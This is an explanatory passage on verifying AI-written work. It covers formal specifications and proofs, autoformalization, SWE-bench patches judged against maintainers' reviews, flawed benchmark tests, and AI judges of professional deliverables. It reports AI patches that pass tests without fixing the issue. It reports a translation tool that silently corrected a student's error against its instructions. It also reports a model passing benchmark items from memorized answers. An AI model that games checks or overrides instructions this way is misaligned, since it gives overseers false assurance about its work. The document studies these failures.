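The 42.3% figure may be too harsh, because a flag from the comparison means only that an attempted proof of agreement failed. Wang and colleagues also picked out 61 of the 762 reference specifications as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. The concrete inputs and outputs give firmer evidence, and they ruled out 23.6% of the accepted files.

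AI-written specifications can also copy mistakes from the program they describe. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements. When a resulting specification let a faulty program through, it was usually because the fault had misled the model, and less often because the specification was too weak. Having a second model review the specifications catches only some of the incorrect ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an AI judge accepted 49 of the 191 AI-written specifications that concrete test cases showed to be wrong.

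### Asking the user about examples

If the user alone can say whether a specification is right, and formal text is hard to read, one solution is to ask the user about examples. Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, a system that does this while an AI model is writing code. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, shows the user one test, and asks whether its expected output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer and asks about another test.

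TiCoder chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly. It scores each test by counting the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then dividing the smaller count by the larger. With ten programs, a test that splits them five and five scores 1, and either approving or rejecting it eliminates half of them. A test that nine programs pass scores 1/9. A test that all ten pass scores 0, and approving it would eliminate none of them.

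For the shared-elements program, TiCoder might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user can settle the question about repeated elements by answering "no", without reading a formula.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this on 15 programmers. Nine worked in academia, though Lahiri describes them all as professional developers. Each did three short tasks. Every task came with four faulty AI-written programs and one correct program from a published set of programming exercises. When the programmers saw only the five programs, they judged them correctly 40% of the time. When they first approved or rejected two tests, this rose to 84%. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

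In another version, the programmers had to type the expected output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who was shown 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply an answer typed 3. This fits the view that recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, although Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

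The jump from 40% to 84% comes from a small study under favourable conditions. The researchers chose tests that would expose at least one bad program, and real tests may expose none. One wrong answer from a user eliminates every correct program.

Larger trials replaced the user with a hidden correct program that answered every question correctly. In one, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of one to two questions to find a test that matched the intent. Fakhoury and colleagues found that asking up to five questions raised the share of tasks with a correct top-ranked program by about 46 percentage points, but they treat this gain as an upper bound for real users.

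TiCoder also cannot ask about anything on which all the candidates agree. Suppose it had worked on the furniture chain's sales report, and every candidate had compared total takings for the quarter. No test would have shown a difference in how they treated the number of days each shop was open, so TiCoder would never have asked the head of the company about it.

### What a proof about software guarantees

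A few approved tests still leave almost all inputs unchecked, so many engineers hope for proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. If the system produces an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the system tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs. In the project, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures, and turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal properties. Claude then proved that the properties hold for every input up to a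 set size, and the kernel of a proof checker called Rocq checked the proofs.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. RBC-Ukraine's news report on the project, *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of data and over 2 GB of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such bugs for years.

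The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of the computer, in which a program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Most laptops and phones use other processors, and many programs run several threads. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and in those cases the proof applies to the patched code, not the version people had been using.

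The proofs also don't establish whether the libraries work as intended. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle would never crash, and it would satisfy the property unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the picture. Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs outside the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

The project could cover so many libraries partly because of the property it chose. Almost everyone who uses a library wants it not to crash, so the team didn't have to ask what each one was for. Proving that a program does everything it should takes a much fuller specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. A machine-checked proof shows that this code does exactly what its specification requires, but experts first spent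 years on the specification.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification matches what people want. Anthropic and Theorem made the first question easier to answer by working on the compiled program itself. That question is much harder to answer when an AI model reads the code and writes its own formal description, because the proof is then about the description rather than the program.

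Tolmach and Klaus cite a case in which researchers asked Claude to describe how a program called Etcd implements Raft, a method that lets several computers keep identical records. Claude mostly reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for correct syntax, but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

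Careful teams face the same problem. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team doesn't promise that the three agree, so someone has to read the Lean statements and check the match by hand.

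### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A specification can also go wrong when it is translated from ordinary language into formal language. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that do this for steps in mathematical arguments. It introduces errors into correct steps and checks whether the errors survive translation.

One correct step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The researchers changed 45 to 51, making the step false. A translation system called Kimina then produced a formal statement in which x was a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the formal statement is true and has a valid proof. A proof checker would rightly accept that proof, and a reader who saw only the verdict would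 believe the altered step was correct.

Cornish and colleagues call it "silent correction" when a system translates a false claim into a true formal statement. All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often, and the ones that were best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models did it significantly less.

*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a tool for checking students' proofs, found a likely cause. Experts judged that the tool had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps into Lean, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean won't compile such a product, so the tool revised its translation until it compiled, which fixed the student's mistake even though the tool had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

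A small slip in logic can also leave a statement with almost no content. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. In other words, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed and would accept a proof of either.

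The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how people can deal with this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. But every kernel could accept a valid proof of a statement other than the Riemann hypothesis. The two organisations that examined the work therefore certified "both the statement and the proof", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

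People could check the statement within a day because it is short and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. Less famous statements are harder to check. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematical statements take part of their meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions.

A developer who publishes as gasstationmanager (2026) set up a registry of AI-written proofs, described in *Updates*, that divides the work in the same way as the Riemann check. Machines verify the proofs, and human experts sign off on the statements. This saves a great deal of reading when a short statement has a long proof, but less when a program's full specification is nearly as long as its code.

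### Why specifications stay incomplete

Better translation would not solve the problem if people can't state their purpose fully. Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. An employer can't watch everything an employee does, so the two agree on terms in advance. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would state what should happen in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which summarises this work, adds that attempts to write one produce complex and strange contracts.

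*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the idea to AI. Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. This rule is like the contract, and it differs from what people value for much the same reasons that a contract differs from what its parties want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be.

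For example, after the mistake about Leeds in the sales report, the company could add a rule that every report must list days when a shop was closed. But the next misleading figure might come from roadworks outside the door, a rival's closing-down sale or a late delivery of sofas. Just 20 such circumstances, each present or absent, could combine in 1,048,576 ways. A general rule such as "mention anything that makes the comparison unfair" can cover many of these, but a script can't apply it because the checker has to decide what is unfair.

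Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts, customs and shared expectations fill in what the text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could connect a contract to these outside sources as people do. Such a system might have inferred, as a colleague would, that a comparison between shops assumes they were open. That inference could still be wrong, though, and the company would have no written rule to check it against.

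Gaps in a specification do less harm when the purpose is narrow. The no-crash proofs are useful even though they leave out nearly everything else about the libraries. A partial specification causes problems when someone treats it as complete. In *Cyber Defence*, a news article on companies building AI for software verification, Metz notes that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once real people use a program.

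People sometimes don't yet know what they want, though contract theory mostly assumes that they do and just can't write all of it down. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for judging AI outputs and turn them into automatic checks. The paper reports "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which would mean nobody could have written them in advance.

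This is a reason to show people some real output before finalizing the specification, much as TiCoder does with its tests. It also complicates the use of human labels. If a person grades 100 reports and her standard shifts around the fortieth, her early and late labels reflect different standards, and a checker that matches all of them applies a standard she never held at any one time.

A shift can also be for better or worse. The head of the furniture chain might read about Bristol's record week and realise that she wants the best and worst week for every shop, which would be a discovery about what she needs. A shift for the worse might happen if she read ten reports that all compare raw takings and came to think that a sales report is supposed to do that.

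## Automated tests compared with the judgement of maintainers

Most software comes with tests that partly specify what it should do. AI developers use these tests to score coding models, so researchers can compare the scores with the opinions of the people who would have to maintain the code.

### How a benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard benchmark for AI coding, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature. A programmer wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) and tests for it. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, then merged the patch.

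The benchmark gives a model the text of the issue and the code from before the patch. The model writes its own patch without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

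*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example of what this procedure can miss. An issue in Django, a framework for building websites, asked for a change in how it hands a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the patch that the maintainers merged converts the password to text first. But the project's test tries only one password, "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 AI-written patches that left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number. The person who wrote the test only wanted to confirm that one particular patch worked, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong patch that someone else might write.

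### METR's study of 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches like these. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

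The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and rated how close it was to being ready to merge.

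The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged all of them. Some of their rejections of AI patches were therefore probably also due to taste or chance. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

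This correction accounts for good patches that reviewers wrongly reject, but not for bad ones they wrongly accept. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 patches are fit to merge. If reviewers accept 68% of those (about 27) and 10% of the other 60 (6), the raw acceptance rate is 33%. Dividing that by 68% gives 49%, which is higher than the true 40%. However, METR concedes that reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, in which case the 68% is too high and the corrected scores are too low.

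The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score after the correction, and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. With only one or two reviewers per project, that range may reflect differences between reviewers as much as differences in the code. Fussiness over final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also counted how many patches maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models still scored only about half as high by this standard as they did on the automated tests.

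METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted most of the rejections into three kinds. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some fixed the issue but broke other code. Others failed at the core task, meaning they didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, quotes METR as calling the core failures "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

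The core failures matter most for whether tests can replace people, because the tests were written to detect unfixed issues. A patch that passes without fixing the issue has, like the Leeds report, met a specification that left out something essential. The tests were not written to measure style, so clumsy code can pass them. If style were the only problem, a user could take a pass to mean that the patch works but needs tidying up.

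The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that area. A higher test score can therefore reflect quite different changes in the work.

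An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers, who did not maintain those projects, then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one failed at the core task.

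These patches still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed the tests, while the original work took a maintainer 1.3 hours on average. The human patches in that study averaged over 500 lines of changed code, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

### The limits of the study and the evidence since

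Each model in the 2026 study had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

The reviews also differed from normal ones. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without continuous integration, the service that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. METR also asked them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to pass.

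The study doesn't settle whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects gaps of this size to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months.

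The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have overtaken. Some evidence on newer models comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presented a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for 150 tasks and marked some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

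Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. On the easier version 1.1, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. Models are improving, but the best still fall well short of what the maintainers asked for. The scores are not acceptance rates, because maintainers do not read each patch and an AI judge applies some of the criteria. They also come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and Epoch AI's summary, *FrontierCode 1.1*, uses Cognition's results.

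Agents do better in everyday use than you might expect from METR's figures. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had merged 71.48% of a large sample of agents' pull requests. Automated checks and reviewers' comments were available there, and the sample included easier work such as documentation, where the rate was 84%. Some patches also go unmerged for reasons other than a judgement on the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists 12 causes and found that workflow and timing played a part, as did failing tests and incomplete fixes.

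Maintainers can also merge work that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to improve software performance. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. A maintainer's decision is closer to the intended purpose than a test result, but since users wanted the software to run faster, measuring its speed would have been a better check than either. The averages also hide large differences between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed merged changes for 90 days, found that on several measures code quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people.

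### Tests that reject correct work

METR found few false rejections. The 31 patches that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. OpenAI found many more false rejections when it examined the benchmark's hardest problems.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed fair. Two years later, it audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

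In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request to make a code-diagram tool use type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a program expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so they reject any solution that calls the function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three bugs.

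OpenAI's result probably differs from METR's because the two groups chose their problems differently. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests would be concentrated. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and were not a random sample either. False acceptances raise a test score and false rejections lower it. Both can affect the same score, so a plausible total doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are right.

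A model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release history. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

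OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while an AI-assisted review did so in only 4.1%.

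### How much better tests would catch

Researchers have tried to repair the benchmark by adding tests. *UTBoost* (2025) used AI-written tests and found 26 problems in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of 584 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests for those problems, 92 were wrong.

Yu and colleagues went further by deliberately looking for weaknesses in the tests. An AI model first writes tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. A model then writes plausible patches that pass every test but contain a subtle mistake, and the system adds tests to catch them. The system also looks for correct patches that the new tests reject, and loosens those tests. Three AI models vote on whether each patch does the same thing as the original.

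The method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 problems. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The method strengthened a similar share of problems in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

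The maintainers in METR's study rejected roughly half of the passing patches, so stronger tests might catch about two-fifths of what maintainers would reject. This comparison is rough because the agents and projects differed, and maintainers might have accepted some of the patches that the new tests rejected.

Tests miss some of the remaining mistakes only because nobody thought to test the relevant code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django patch that correctly changes the function `escape()` but omits a necessary change in `urlize()`, which depends on it. The tests cover only `escape()`, so the patch passes. A maintainer who knew how the two functions were connected could write the missing test in minutes.

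### Turning maintainers' reasons into checks

Lu and colleagues show how many of a maintainer's reasons for rejecting a patch can be checked by a machine once they are written down. FrontierCode checks each reason with a different method.

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests run on the patch. For open-ended tasks, an AI model first adapts the tests to details such as function names. |
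| It breaks nothing and follows the build and style rules | The project's own commands must finish without an error. |
| Its new tests are meaningful | The new tests run on the old code, where they must fail. |
| It changes only what it needs to | Limits apply to the files and the number of lines it may change. An AI model sometimes checks where the changes fall. |
| The code is readable and fits the project | An AI judge grades it against written instructions. |

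Running new tests on the old code takes little effort and would catch a common fault. A test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix did anything. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests included with the merged patches passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases.

Code quality is harder to test because two patches can behave identically today and differ only when someone changes the program later. One FrontierCode task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that the program should use to print all its warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but if a programmer later redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainers treated this as a blocker, though no test of the program's present output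 could detect it.

Writing such criteria takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. They tested their criteria with deliberately bad patches to see whether any would pass, and wrote valid alternatives to find criteria that were too rigid. Lu and colleagues report that this made false acceptances 81% less common than in SWE-bench Pro, although elsewhere they give the same figure for both false acceptances and false rejections.

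Cognition has since added criteria for unstated requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if a reported bug also exists in a similar part of the program, the patch should fix it in both places. The closer scrutiny also revealed faults in the human work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the merged patch missed. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

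## AI judges that grade finished work

FrontierCode uses an AI judge for readability because no script can measure it. With much professional work, a script can't measure quality at all. A market analysis, a floor plan or an advert has no test suite, and a client accepts or rejects it as a whole. Companies and researchers increasingly use AI judges to grade such work, and some have compared the judges' verdicts with those of experts.

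### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that used one. It describes three steps: define the task and the criteria, set up the model, and validate its judgements, often against experts.

The criteria start from an idea such as "a good summary", which is too vague to score. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstract things such as democracy. Someone defines the idea, turns the definition into criteria, and uses the criteria to produce scores. Meaning can get lost at each stage. Coherence and informativeness are properties of the summary itself, but its usefulness depends on who reads it, when and why.

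The judge then receives the work and the criteria, usually with the original request. Some judges also get a reference answer, source documents, or software for opening files.

A judge can score each piece of work separately, either on a scale such as 0 to 100 or against a rubric, which is a list of requirements. It can also compare two pieces and pick the better one. This pairwise comparison avoids having to decide what a score of 70 means, but the better of two reports may still be useless. Designers can address this by using a professional's work as one of the two, so that the result shows whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Some tests combine the methods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one that uses rubric grades and pairwise comparisons to produce an Elo rating, a type of rating also used for chess players.

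A threshold turns a score into a pass or a fail. If the head of the furniture chain finds that useful reports mostly score above 70, she can pass everything above 70. Moving the threshold to 85 would let through fewer useless reports but also reject more useful ones. People usually calibrate a judge by moving this threshold or rewriting the judge's instructions. Mercor (2026), for example, refined the instructions for its APEX-Agents judge after researchers there had labelled 1,407 rubric items by hand.

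What an AI judge is shown can matter more than which model is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

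Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large set of claims with three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source material and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so even the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. The researchers work for an AI company. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from theory failed, but this comparison doesn't depend on the theory.

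Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

A more capable judge wouldn't have detected the problem with the Leeds report either. With only the report and the database, it could at best have flagged the fall in takings as needing an explanation.

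### When a correct answer exists

AI judges do best when they only have to compare an answer with a known result. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on long data analyses, such as a series of 36 questions about where Netflix might find new markets. Later questions build on earlier ones, and an agent may have to return to a score from before it was adjusted. The researchers obtained a reference answer to each question by running code. The AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference in meaning and in numbers, whatever its format.

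To audit the judge, three people graded 450 answers, 150 each. They followed the same instructions as the judge and saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the judge's verdicts. Their grades matched the judge's on 419 answers, or 93%.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| People found it correct | 207 | 9 (false rejections) |
| People found it wrong | 22 (false acceptances) | 212 |

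The judge was somewhat lenient, passing 229 answers while people passed 216. The difference would raise a model's score on this sample by about three percentage points.

Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who passed these shares of answers at random would agree about half the time, so kappa here is (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.86. The imaginary judge of 100 sales reports agreed with the head of the company almost as often, 88% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.28 because both passed nearly everything and would have agreed 83% of the time by chance.

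The audit shows that the judge compares answers with references much as people do. Because those people relied on the same references, the audit can't show that the references are right or that the analysis would be useful to anyone.

Agreement was lower on a question that called for more interpretation. Xu and colleagues had an AI agent sort wrong answers by the cause of the mistake. People who labelled 200 of these without seeing the agent's label chose the same cause 81.5% of the time. People who saw the agent's label and evidence for another 200 judged the label appropriate 89% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases. Seeing the label first probably swayed them, so an audit that shows reviewers the judge's verdict is likely to make the judge look better than it is.

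### Professional work without an answer key

For most professional work, experts disagree about which version is better. OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Each task would take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled AI and human deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons.

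The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A gap of five points looks small, but it is larger than it seems because the experts' own disagreements blur it. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

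*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71, which gives *p* ≈ 0.82

If the grader picks the better deliverable with probability *q*, it agrees with an expert when

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.66, which gives *q* ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions, the grader is wrong in about 25% of comparisons and an expert in about 18%. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, because they make mistakes independently and two can outvote one who is wrong. Asking the same grader three times would help less if it repeated its mistakes. Real comparisons include ties and differences of taste, so these figures are only illustrative.

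Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they don't offer automated results for every task. Work on GDPval tasks is also easier to judge than ordinary work in one respect, because the prompts state the full context of each task, unlike the request for the sales report.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor. The 66% agreement rate is for the 2025 grader, and a newer one may well agree with experts more often.

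A more recent experiment doesn't show much improvement, at least in science. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra judge each of the 135 resulting papers four times. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, scientists agreed with the judge on the direction of the research in every case, but on its scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. RAND, an American research organisation, also describes existing AI judges as poorly aligned with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

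### The Remote Labor Index judge

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, input files and the work a paid professional delivered. People compare an AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would consider it at least as good. When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

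Grading these projects by hand gets more expensive as the benchmark grows, so the researchers built a judge, an agent running on a leading AI model. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI system's work.

The researchers calibrated the judge on work from four earlier systems: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of that work, and the researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. They then used the judge with the same threshold on work from two newer models.

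| | People accepted | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

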